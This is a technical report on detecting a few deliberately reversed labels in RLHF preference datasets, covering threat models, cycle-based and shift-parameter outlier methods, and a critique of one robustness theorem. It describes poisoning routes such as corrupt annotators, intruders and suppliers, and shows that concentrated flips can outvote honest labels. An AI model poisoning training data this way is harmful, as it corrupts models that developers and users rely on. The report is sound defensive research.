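# Locating a small number of tampered preference labels in a fine-tuning dataset

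## Preference labels, how they can be tampered with, and what locating a flip means

Each record in a preference dataset, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it and a one-bit label marking which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another language model. After a language model's initial training on text, developers use preference data to train it to give answers that people like, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

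Someone who wants to change the trained model can reverse a few preference labels and leave the rest of the dataset unchanged. A label reversed for that purpose is a flip, and the corruption fraction is the number of flips k divided by the number of labels n. A developer who suspects flips may struggle to find them, because the prompt and both responses in a flipped record are genuine, and ordinary datasets already contain many wrong labels that nobody planted.

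### How a model learns from labels

The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. With a one-point lead, the better response has a 73% chance, and with a two-point lead, 88%. So even with perfect scores, some honest judges will pick the weaker response.

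A reward model learns the scores from the labels. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the usual loss for one pair as −log σ(m), where the margin m is the score of the response marked preferred minus the score of the other. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the dataset. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model being fine-tuned until its responses get high scores.

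Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, spell out the substitution behind it. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response a on prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) for the same probability in the model before tuning. If the trained model is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

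r(x, a) = β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β log Z(x),

where the constant β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of b from the reward of a. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains nothing but the model's own probabilities, and the same −log σ(m) loss applies.

In both methods, a flip changes the sign of the margin. Suppose the model already scores the better response two points higher. The slope of the loss at margin m has size σ(−m), so a correct label pushes the two scores apart with strength 0.12. A flipped label pushes them together with strength 0.88, about seven times as hard. A wrong label on a clear case therefore affects training more than its rarity suggests. The same applies to an honest annotator's mistakes.

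### Where the reversal can happen

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) defines the attack as reversing the outcomes of some comparisons while keeping the dataset the same size. A string of n zeros and ones marks which labels changed, and locating the flips means recovering that string from the altered dataset. The difficulty depends mainly on what the defender can compare the dataset with, which varies with where the attacker reversed the labels.

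The first possibility is a dishonest annotator. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers can sign up on crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, get hired through an outsourcing firm, bribe existing annotators, or infect a user's device with malware that submits false choices. The defender has no correct copy to restore because no honest label was ever recorded. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify the flips, since any of them might be an unusual but sincere preference.

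That seems right for a label seen alone, but a developer who runs the annotation usually also has the annotator's identity, that person's other labels, and other people's votes on the same pair. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a paper on a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that the dataset's builders removed annotators whom they distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. But with about 1,000 annotators, any two of them rarely judged the same items, which limits such comparisons.

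A large pool of annotators also limits how many labels one dishonest annotator can flip. For a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators and collected three to five judgments per pair. Across the 40,476 pairs that survived filtering, that averages roughly 19 to 32 judgments per annotator. An annotator with an average workload could not flip hundreds of labels alone. The builders also kept only the three judgments per pair that agreed best, so they would often have discarded a lone false one.

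An intruder or an employee can also change labels in storage, after the annotators have answered honestly. A plain-language summary of *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes an attacker quietly doing this to an existing dataset. In this case a correct version did exist, and the defender may still have a copy or a fingerprint of it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change whenever the data change, and they explicitly mention RLHF data.

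One hash for the whole file shows that something changed but not where. A separate hash for each record locates every flip without statistics, and because a label is a single bit, the defender can repair each flip by reversing it. The hashes help only if someone computed them before the intruder arrived and stored them where the intruder could not replace them.

Honest edits also complicate the comparison, because a changed label does not prove tampering. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) deliberately reversed labels in a pool of 14 million pairs they had discarded, and their reward models improved when trained on the result. This is a good reason to follow the NSA's further advice that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and that the record of changes should allow additions but no deletions.

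The third place where labels can be tampered with is the supplier. Many developers buy annotation. Scale AI and Translated, for example, recruited and managed the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that itself reverses labels on a topic chosen by the attacker. The customer may have only the delivered file, and a hash taken on delivery can't reveal labels that were flipped earlier. The NSA suggests that customers ask for formal certification that the data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier could sign this because it carelessly missed the flips or because it is dishonest.

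The records behind each label would be more useful. Wang and colleagues' annotators wrote one or two sentences to justify every choice, so if a supplier or intruder reversed a label but forgot to change the text, the two would visibly contradict each other. The individual votes would expose a flip in the same way, as would a language model's scores if it scored each response separately. Whether a buyer receives any of these records depends on the contract.

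### How many labels there are to search

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, give the sizes of four commonly used preference datasets: Anthropic HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2-Preference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a dataset used to train a reward model, which mixes public and in-house data. Liu and colleagues assembled SynPref-40M, to their knowledge the largest curated collection of preference pairs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced Arena Webdev Preferences, a newer dataset with purely human labels, in which users chose between websites built by two hidden models.

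| Dataset | Preference pairs | Who judged | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 | crowdworkers | two |
| UltraFeedback (two-response version) | 60,917 | GPT-4 | several, cut down to two |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81,105 | people and AI together | several generated, two per record |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | three to five people per pair | two |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | three to five people per pair | two |
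| Nemotron-Cascade mixture (2025) | 82,000 | mixed | two per record |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million, of which 26 million kept | people and AI together | varies by source, two per record |
| Arena Webdev Preferences (2026) | 6,858 | users | two |

The last column matters because a prompt with only two responses usually has a single label, so no other label on that prompt can contradict it. Most human-labelled datasets are like this. AI-labelled datasets often start with more responses per prompt but discard the surplus comparisons. For example, in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an algorithm selects one pair of responses for each prompt, and a language model scores both on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

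Some preference labels are set by how the responses were generated, without a judge. For part of the Nemotron-Cascade mixture, the developers told a strong model to write bad responses and paired these with good responses from a weaker model. A defender who keeps the generation recipe can check those labels without having the responses judged.

### How often honest judges disagree

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a set of 1,350 pairs about how AI agents handle private information, two annotators agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. PrivacyAlign's annotators had a κ of 0.606.

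Published values of κ vary widely, and much of the variation reflects how much disagreement the dataset builders removed before measuring. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. HelpSteer2's builders report 0.706 for its helpfulness ratings, after removing annotators they distrusted and keeping only the three most similar of up to five ratings. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 on the three closest votes, after excluding pairs on which even those votes differed widely.

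These figures use a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and they do not all measure agreement on the same judgment, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a κ near 0.9 describes data from which a filter has already removed most of the disagreement. The lower figures are a better guide to how often a single honest annotator disagrees with the others.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is tiny, but differences in taste between people cannot explain this inconsistency.

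Language models did not offer a fixed standard either in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026). Three model judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), chose the second response more than 60% of the time, although the order was random.

If every pair had a right answer and each judge missed it independently with probability e, two judges would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 13% gives 77% agreement, close to the PrivacyAlign figure, and the 68% from the repeated judgments corresponds to an error rate of 20%. In practice, disagreement concentrates on close calls, and some of it is not error. HelpSteer2 tolerated moderate differences between annotators partly because these can stem from individual preference.

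This makes an honest minority opinion look like a flip. Suppose 87% of careful readers would prefer response a in some pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.9 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the only annotator who sees the pair belongs to the other 13%, the file will list b as the winner. If the annotator instead agrees with the majority and an attacker then flips the label, the file will contain the same prompt, responses and label. Any score a defender computes from that record, including the margin, must therefore be the same in both cases.

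Separating tampered labels from honest errors takes evidence from outside the record, such as the annotator's identity, an earlier copy of the file, or a pattern across many suspicious labels. Patterns are promising because attackers have a purpose. In one family of Wu and colleagues' attacks, the attacker flips the pairs that most resemble the outcome they want to promote or suppress. But honest errors can form patterns too, for instance when annotators favour long responses whatever their quality.

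### The running example

This report compares very different methods on the same running example, a dataset of n = 100,000 labels (close to the size of the Nemotron-Cascade mixture) with k = 300 flips. Among the other 99,700 labels, 13% are honest errors, which careful reviewers would reverse although nobody tampered with them.

The 0.3% corruption fraction comes from Wu and colleagues, whose attack on a safety-training reward model succeeded almost every time when it corrupted that share of the labels. The 13% figure comes from Min and colleagues, whose human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen Anthropic HH pairs and judged 13 mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 ties.

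With a sample of only 100, the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 21%, and the share will differ in other datasets. The example also treats ties as correct labels. This makes the defender's task look easier than it is, because a reviewer who sees no difference between two responses cannot recognise a flip between them.

Thirteen per cent of 99,700 is 12,961, or about 43 honest errors for every flip. The ends of the interval give ratios of 27 and 70.

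### Detecting, locating and neutralising

A defender can have several goals, and a method that achieves one may be useless for another. Detecting means concluding that the dataset contains flips, without identifying which labels were flipped. A mismatch in a whole-file hash is enough for this, provided nobody made an authorised edit.

Locating means naming the flipped labels. A method locates them exactly if its list contains every flip and nothing else. It locates them nearly if its mistakes, counting both missed flips and wrongly accused labels, are few compared with k. Two shares describe such a list:

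- precision = flips on the list / all labels on the list
- recall = flips on the list / k

In the running example, a list of 310 labels that includes 290 of the 300 flips has a precision of 94% and a recall of 97%. The 20 wrongly flagged labels and 10 missed flips add up to 30 mistakes, a tenth of k, and most people would call that near location. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a method that flags nothing classifies 99.7% of the labels correctly.

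Neutralising means training a model that behaves as though the flips were absent, whether or not anyone knows where they are. Bukharin and colleagues aim both to neutralise corrupted labels, by learning an accurate reward function despite them, and to locate them. Yeh and Li compare 13 methods of cleaning preference data and judge each by the quality of the model trained on the cleaned dataset. A method could do well on that measure by removing thousands of honest errors while leaving every flip in place.

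Conversely, a wrong label is not necessarily a flip, which limits any attempt to locate flips by looking for wrong labels. Suppose a reviewer who never errs checks all 100,000 labels, and the attacker reversed only labels that had been right. (An attacker who flipped labels at random would sometimes correct an honest error.) The reviewer flags 13,261 labels, including all 300 flips, so recall is perfect but precision is 2.3%. Picking labels at random would give a precision of 0.3%, so even a perfect reviewer improves precision by a factor of less than eight.

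## How other labels can contradict a flipped one

A defender who has only the data file can find a flipped label only if other labels predict its correct value. They can do so through other comparisons of the same responses, or through features that different prompts share. A linear model shows how much evidence each source supplies.

### Removing the scores from the equations

Write each label as a number y, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did. (Some datasets also record how strong the preference was, and y can then take other values.) The model is

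y = Xθ + e.

Here θ is the vector of unknown scores, one per response. Each row of X corresponds to one label, with +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, so Xθ lists the score differences. The vector e records the flips and is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Flipping a one-bit label puts +2 or −2 in the matching entry. Honest errors add noise, which we leave out for now.

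The defender knows y and X but neither θ nor e. Fortunately, θ drops out. Let P be the projection onto the space orthogonal to the columns of X:

P = I − X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Since PX = 0, multiplying the model by P leaves

Py = Pe.

Only the flips remain in these equations. If n labels connect p responses into a single network, n − p + 1 of the equations are independent. Since e has n unknowns, many different sets of flips fit the data, and the defender has to look for the sparsest. A set of flips can't be detected if e = Xδ for some change of scores δ, because then Pe = 0 and the file looks like an honest dataset with scores θ + δ.

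### Cycles of comparisons

Draw each response as a point and each label as a line between two points. The equations that survive the projection then correspond to the cycles in the drawing. Around a triangle the score differences cancel,

(θ_A − θ_B) + (θ_B − θ_C) + (θ_C − θ_A) = 0,

so the sum of the three labels contains nothing but errors. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, built a ranking method on this fact, now known as HodgeRank. It splits any set of comparisons into a part that follows from scores, a part that runs around triangles and a part that runs around longer loops.

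A one-bit label records which response won but not by how much, so the labels around a consistent triangle add up to +1 or −1, whereas exact score differences would add up to zero. A total of +3 or −3 means the labels form a loop, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. This happens if the true order is A, B, C and an attacker flips the label on A and C. Reversing any one of the three labels would restore a consistent order, so the loop doesn't show which label the attacker flipped.

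A fourth response sometimes settles the matter. Take the true order A, B, C, D, with a label on all six pairs:

- If the attacker flips A–D, two triangles turn into loops, A–B–D and A–C–D. The only label they share is A–D, so a defender who assumes a single flip has found it.
- If the attacker flips A–C, only A–B–C turns into a loop, and three suspects remain.
- If the attacker flips A–B, there is no loop. The labels describe the order B, A, C, D perfectly.

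The same count works for longer rankings. Flipping the label between two responses d places apart creates d − 1 loops. If only one label is flipped, it therefore can't be detected when the responses are adjacent. When they are two places apart, the single loop shows that a label is wrong but not which one, and when they are three or more places apart, the flipped label can be identified. *Spectral Ranking using Seriation* (2014) proves a matching result for an algorithm that ranks items by how similar their wins and losses are. The algorithm recovers the true order after one reversed comparison if the two items are more than two places apart, and no method can do so if they are adjacent.

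For several flips, the paper's guarantee requires all the items involved to be more than two places from one another. Random flips are likely to meet this condition only if their number is small compared with the square root of the number of items. For 1,000 items, which give 499,500 comparisons, that square root is about 32. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may well tolerate more flips.

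Honest errors also make flipped labels harder to find. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) analyses rankings in which every pair gets one label and labels are wrong at random. In the order that best fits the labels, even the most misplaced item is off by a number of places that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But only one noisy label directly compares any two neighbours, so we shouldn't expect to recover the exact order. A flip between near-equals may therefore go undetected, but it distorts training less than a flip on a clear case.

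A loop can also occur without any mistake. Jiang and colleagues point out that a majority can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even when each voter is consistent, and that one person who weighs several criteria can do the same.

### Outlier detection in crowdsourced rankings

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, turned the projection into a working method for crowds who compare videos and images. Their Huber-LASSO chooses the e that minimises

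½‖Py − Pe‖² + λ Σ|eᵢ|.

The first term is small when e accounts for the loops. The second, the LASSO penalty, sets most entries of e to exactly zero. Together they are equivalent to fitting scores with Huber's loss, which grows quadratically for small residuals but only linearly for large ones. Each eᵢ acts as a shift parameter for one label, and logistic models can use the same approach.

With a very large λ, the method flags nothing. As λ falls, labels enter e one after another, and those that enter earlier are more suspect. Xu and colleagues advise using this order directly when automatic ways of choosing λ fail, which can happen when outliers are numerous and small. The last step is to drop the flagged labels and refit the scores by ordinary least squares, because the penalty biases the first estimates.

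Tracing the whole path is slow on large datasets. The same paper therefore offers Linearized Bregman Iteration, which starts from z = 0 and e = 0 and repeats two updates:

z ← z + Δt · P(y − e)
e ← κ · shrink(z)

The shrink function sets entries between −1 and 1 to zero and moves the others one unit towards zero. Unexplained inconsistency builds up in z, and a label's entry in e becomes nonzero once its entry in z goes above 1 or below −1. Stopping early keeps e sparse. Δt sets the step size and κ sets the damping. A single run replaces a separate fit for every λ.

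Xu and colleagues prove that Huber-LASSO with a suitable λ flags no honest label, with probability at least 1 − 2/n, if two conditions hold. First, the columns of P for the flips must be linearly independent, which rules out flipping every comparison that links one group of responses to the rest. Second, no honest label's column may be too easy to reproduce by combining the flips' columns. A lone triangle violates the second condition because its three labels have the same column, up to sign. To find every flip as well, the method also needs the flips to be large relative to the noise. If the flips are too small or the second condition fails, the corresponding guarantee holds less than half the time. Linearized Bregman Iteration works under nearly the same conditions.

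In simulations the method did very well. Xu and colleagues drew comparisons among 16 items, reversed a random share of them and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest label. These are averages over 20 runs of Huber-LASSO:

| Labels among 16 items | 5% flipped | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.903 | 0.782 | 0.503 |
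| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.501 |

Linearized Bregman Iteration scored almost the same. But the test was much easier than a preference dataset. Sixteen items form only 120 pairs, so each pair received between 8 and 42 labels on average. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) treats disagreement between labels on one pair as a two-edge cycle, and this simulation had many of those. More importantly, every honest label followed the true order, so any label that contradicted that order was a flip, whereas in the running example 43 out of 44 wrong labels are honest errors.

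Without that assumption, the 2014 method flagged upsets in the experiments on real data. Among 1,230 basketball games from one NBA season, its thirteen strongest outliers included the Milwaukee Bucks' 98–79 win over the Los Angeles Lakers, a far better team that year. In tennis, it picked out matches that low-ranked players had won against high-ranked ones. A defender hunting for tampering would count these upsets as false alarms.

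*Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) speeds up the search with simpler procedures. One of them fits the scores, drops the K labels with the largest residuals, refits, and repeats until nothing changes. It ran roughly 40 to 80 times as fast as LASSO in most of the paper's simulations, but the user must supply K. An adaptive version estimates K by counting the labels that disagree with the fitted ranking. On one video from a crowdsourced dataset, it marked 716 of 3,840 labels (19%) as outliers. That is a plausible rate of ordinary disagreement, so a handful of flipped labels would not stand out among them.

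The two procedures also disagreed about a pair of neighbouring videos on which the raters had split 15 to 17. One discarded the 15 votes and the other discarded the 17. Xu and colleagues report that most detection mistakes occur between neighbouring items, as counting loops predicts.

Other comparisons can outweigh the votes on a pair. In the 2014 study, seven raters preferred one image and four preferred another. After removing outliers elsewhere in the data, the method ranked the minority's choice higher. The researchers then collected 20 careful judgments in a laboratory, and 80% of these agreed with the minority.

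### When each response appears in only one pair

These methods are hard to use on preference data because each response appears in too few comparisons, not because there are too many labels. In an image-reconstruction test, Linearized Bregman Iteration handled 346,737 comparisons among 29,322 pixels, with outliers in 10% of the comparisons. Its error was 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for ordinary least squares. But each pixel appeared in about 24 comparisons, whereas a response in most human-labelled preference datasets appears in one.

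In the running example, 100,000 labels connect 200,000 responses into 100,000 separate pairs, so the graph has no cycles. For every label, flipped or not, some pair of scores for its two responses fits perfectly. The projection P is therefore zero, and the equation Py = Pe reduces to 0 = 0. Even with randomly chosen comparisons, connecting 200,000 responses into the kind of graph the theory assumes would take millions of labels.

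*CURATRON* (2024) has the same difficulty, although it addresses language-model preferences directly. It arranges the comparisons in a matrix with a row and a column for every response, then separates a regular pattern from sparse corruption. Under its assumptions, every entry it identifies as corrupted is corrupted. It treats missing comparisons as corruption too, which makes sense when few are missing. In the running example, however, only one in 200,000 of the about 20 billion pairs formed by the 200,000 responses has a label.

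All the redundancy must therefore come from features shared between prompts. A reward model computes its scores from the text, so two responses that it represents similarly get similar scores. In the linear model, θ holds one weight per feature instead of one score per response, and each row of X holds the difference between two responses' features. With 4,096 features, the projection leaves at least 95,904 equations. If refusals win in nearly every pair about making explosives, a label on which the refusal lost will stand out.

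This evidence depends on the model's features. If the model lacks a feature that explains an honest choice, that choice looks like an error. If it has too many features, it can fit every label and leave no residuals, as happens when every response has its own score. The defender must therefore limit how closely the model fits the labels, for example by stopping training early.

### Why the local majority decides

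Suppose the 300 flips all fall on one topic with 500 pairs, and each of those pairs compares the same two kinds of answer. The linear model then reduces to yᵢ = θ + eᵢ, with a single θ for the topic, and the projection subtracts the average label. If we ignore honest errors, the 200 honest labels are +1 and the 300 flips are −1, so the average is −0.2. The honest labels have residuals of +1.2 and the flips have residuals of −0.8, so a defender who flags the largest residuals will pick out the honest labels.

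Fitting the Bradley-Terry model leads to the same result. The best estimate of the score difference is log(200/300) = −0.41, so the reward model learns the flipped preference and gives every honest label a negative margin. Corrupted labels make up 60% of the labels on this topic, though still only 0.3% of the whole dataset.

If 13% of labels are honest errors, as in the running example, and the attacker again reversed only correct labels, 300 flips outvote the correct labels on any topic with up to about 705 pairs. The next table shows what a defender who knew which topic to search would find by flagging every label that disagreed with the topic's majority.

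| Pairs on the topic | Flips as a share of the topic | Labels flagged | Flips among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 174 | none |
| 1,000 | 30% | 391 | 300 (77%) |
| 5,000 | 6% | 911 | 300 (33%) |
| 100,000 (the whole dataset) | 0.3% | 13,261 | 300 (2.3%) |

Concentrating the flips helps the defender at first, because fewer honest errors surround them. Once the flips and errors together outnumber the correct labels around them, the search returns only correct labels. An attacker with a narrow purpose may cause this without trying. Wu and colleagues' attackers flipped the pairs that most resembled a target outcome, which tends to concentrate the flips.

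Real reward models separate topics less cleanly than this. If a model scores refusals about explosives partly from what it learned on refusals about poisons, the poison labels also count towards the majority, and the attacker has to flip more labels. The number of extra flips depends on how widely the model shares features across topics, which this arithmetic does not account for.

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proves an exact version of the majority rule for comparison graphs. It assumes that each honest comparison gives the true probability that one item beats the other, as it would after unlimited votes. Under this assumption, the data determine the true scores if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, honest comparisons between the groups outnumber corrupted ones.

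Their example has five items and seven comparisons. The attacker alters the three comparisons that link two weak items to the other three, which moves the weak items into the top two places. All seven comparisons then agree with the new scores, so no cycle shows the change. If only a few comparisons link two well-studied groups, the attacker needs to alter only a few.

Agarwal and colleagues find that in large random graphs, the data determine the correct answer as long as less than a quarter of each item's comparisons are corrupted. If the items are split in half, about half of each item's comparisons are with items in the other half, and an attacker who corrupts half of those has corrupted a quarter of the item's total. Random flips are easier to withstand, which is why the simulated AUC stayed high until the corruption fraction approached one half. Even when the data determine the answer,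 finding the corrupted comparisons efficiently is harder. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm looks for a small set of comparisons whose removal would break every inconsistent cycle. In sparse graphs, the share of corrupted comparisons it is guaranteed to handle shrinks slowly as the number of items grows.

No method can reliably identify the flipped labels from the file alone once they make up half of the labels on a topic. If 250 labels favour one kind of answer and 250 favour the other, the attacker could have produced either group, and the file would be the same. A method that uses only the file must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it is wrong in one of them.

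*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) extends the argument to dishonest voters who know the honest votes and can coordinate their own. With enough comparisons, its algorithm ranks reliably as long as such voters are a minority by some fixed margin. If they make up half or more, no algorithm can recover the scores with probability above one half for every possible set of true scores. Deciding which labels are right then requires information from outside the file, such as a trusted person's fresh judgments on a few pairs from the topic.

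## Fitting a reward model and the flips together

As long as honest labels are the majority on each topic, a defender can try to estimate the reward and the flips in a single fit. Each label gets its own shift parameter, a number that can make an implausible label more plausible, and a penalty keeps most shifts at zero. The labels with nonzero shifts are the suspects. The Huber-LASSO of Xu and colleagues works this way, but it treats a one-bit label as a measured score difference. For a reward model, the shift should go inside the Bradley-Terry formula.

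### From regression outliers to preference labels

Statisticians first used shift parameters in linear regression. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, studied the version that penalises Σ|δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute shifts, and found that it locates outliers badly. In one test, they used a standard artificial dataset of 75 observations, in which the first ten are outliers and the next four are valid observations with extreme inputs. The method flagged the four valid observations and none of the ten outliers, and no choice of penalty strength stopped it from flagging those four.

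Two effects cause this. In masking, several outliers pull the fit towards themselves and so stop looking unusual. In swamping, the distorted fit makes honest observations look wrong. She and Owen classified all 75 observations correctly by switching to hard thresholding, which leaves a large shift at full size instead of shrinking it. They also warn that robust estimation and outlier identification are different problems, because even someone who knew the true regression coefficients would misclassify observations where the errors of good and bad ones overlap.

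*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) applies the idea to binary labels by adding a shift to each example's log-odds. This is equivalent to giving the model n extra features, where the i-th feature is 1 for example i and 0 for all others, so the problem stays convex and standard software can fit it.

The most encouraging result for locating flips came from a colon cancer dataset of 62 tissue samples, each with 2,000 gene readings. Biological evidence suggested that nine of the "tumour" and "normal" labels were wrong. Tibshirani's method gave nonzero shifts to seven samples, all among those nine, and every shift was in the right direction. If those nine labels were the wrong ones, precision was 100% and recall 78%. But about 15% of the labels in this dataset were suspect, and whether a tissue is a tumour is much less a matter of opinion than which of two answers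 is better.

Tibshirani also found that the method helped less when the errors clustered near the decision boundary, where they already do little harm to ordinary logistic regression, and when an automatic system had made the same mistake on many similar examples. On the dataset with these repeated mistakes, cross-validation gave a penalty so strong that nearly all shifts were zero. Tibshirani instead set the penalty so that the share of nonzero shifts roughly matched the known error rate, about 4%, but a defender looking for flips would seldom know that rate.

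*Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) extended Huber-LASSO to comparisons between items with features, which makes labels on some items evidence about labels on others. In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues added shift parameters to reward models and DPO, and called the method R³M.

### A threshold on the margin

R³M adds a shift δᵢ to the margin mᵢ of each label and minimises

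Σ [−log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|].

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first computes the best shift for each label in the current batch while holding the reward model fixed. It then holds those shifts fixed and updates the reward model by gradient descent. The first step takes almost no compute because a formula gives the best shift directly.

For a positive shift, the slope of label i's term with respect to δᵢ is σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) − 1 + λ. It is zero when

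σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) = 1 − λ, or mᵢ + δᵢ = log(1/λ − 1).

For a negative shift, the slope is σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) − 1 − λ, which is always below zero, so moving the shift up towards zero always lowers the loss. The best shift is therefore

δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0}.

It is positive exactly when mᵢ < log(1/λ − 1), or equivalently σ(mᵢ) < 1 − λ. R³M therefore flags a label when the fitted model gives it a probability below 1 − λ.

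Two labels show how much depends on λ. The model contradicts the first and mildly agrees with the second.

| | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Fitted probability of the label | 12% | 62% |
| Shift with λ = 0.8 (flags below 20%) | 0.61 | 0 |
| Shift with λ = 0.3 (flags below 70%) | 2.85 | 0.35 |

With λ = 0.3, the second label counts as an outlier even though the model assigns it a probability above 0.5 of being right. This happens for any λ below 0.5.

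The formula also means that sorting flagged labels by shift gives the same order as sorting them by margin. A defender with the fitted reward model can therefore ignore the shifts and get the same list by applying a cut-off to the margins. If R³M locates flips better than a margin cut-off on an ordinary reward model, it must be because its reward model is better.

The fit does differ from ordinary training, where a label's pull on the scores can approach 1. Substituting the best shift back into the loss leaves −log σ(m) unchanged above the threshold and turns it into a straight line of slope −λ below, so the pull can never exceed λ. The first label in the table would normally pull with strength 0.88. This falls to 0.8 with λ = 0.8 and to 0.3 with λ = 0.3. The label still pulls in the wrong direction, because the shift only raises its probability to 1 − λ and does not reverse the label.

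A cap on every label's pull can also work against the defender. In the previous section's example, 300 flips outnumber 200 honest labels on one topic, and ordinary training gives the flipped preference a probability of 60%. With λ = 0.5, R³M limits the pull of each honest label to 0.5, so the two sides balance at a probability of 67% instead. The method flags all 200 honest labels and none of the flips, and the reward model ends up further from the truth than it would without the shifts.

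### What Theorem 4.4 guarantees

The published abstract by Bukharin and colleagues states that R³M provably identifies outliers if their number grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of labels. This claim is supported by their Theorem 4.4, which concerns a simplified setting with p combinations of prompt and response, each with its own reward. At most k of the true shifts are nonzero, and none is larger than a constant C. A second constant, B, limits the sum of the squared rewards.

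Write m̂ᵢ and δ̂ᵢ for the fitted margin and shift of label i, and m*ᵢ and δ*ᵢ for the true ones. If λ = 1/n, the theorem says that with high probability

(1/n) Σ(m̂ᵢ − m*ᵢ)² + (1/n) Σ(δ̂ᵢ − δ*ᵢ)² ≤ (4/γ²) · (4k + C₀p)/n.

C₀ is a universal constant, and 1/γ = 2 + e^(−M) + e^M with M = √2·B + C. When p stays fixed and k grows more slowly than n, the right-hand side goes to zero. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the learned reward can be as accurate as if the data contained no outliers.

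The trouble starts with λ. The theorem averages the loss over the n labels but leaves the penalty as a plain sum:

(1/n) Σ −log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ Σ|δᵢ|.

A penalty of λ here has the same effect as a penalty of nλ in the per-label formula, although the paper uses the same letter for both. The theorem's λ = 1/n therefore corresponds to λ = 1 in the per-label formula. At that value R³M would flag no labels, because a label's probability would have to be below zero.

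One can check this directly. For a positive shift, the slope of the averaged objective is

(1/n)[σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) − 1] + 1/n = σ(mᵢ + δᵢ)/n.

This is always positive, so any positive shift makes the objective worse. Negative shifts also make it worse, so every fitted shift is zero for any data, and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood. Theorem 4.4 therefore shows that, in training without shifts, a few corrupted labels do limited damage to the average accuracy of the scores.

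Adjusting the constant slightly would not help. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as the strongest pull any label exerts on its own shift, and it uses the fact that this pull never exceeds 1/n. But a penalty that large keeps every shift at zero.

The error bound has a separate weakness that would remain even if the fitted shifts were not zero. If a defender guesses that no label is a flip, the second sum on the left is at most kC²/n. The bound allows at least 16k/(γ²n), which is always more than 16 times as much because 1/γ is larger than e^C.

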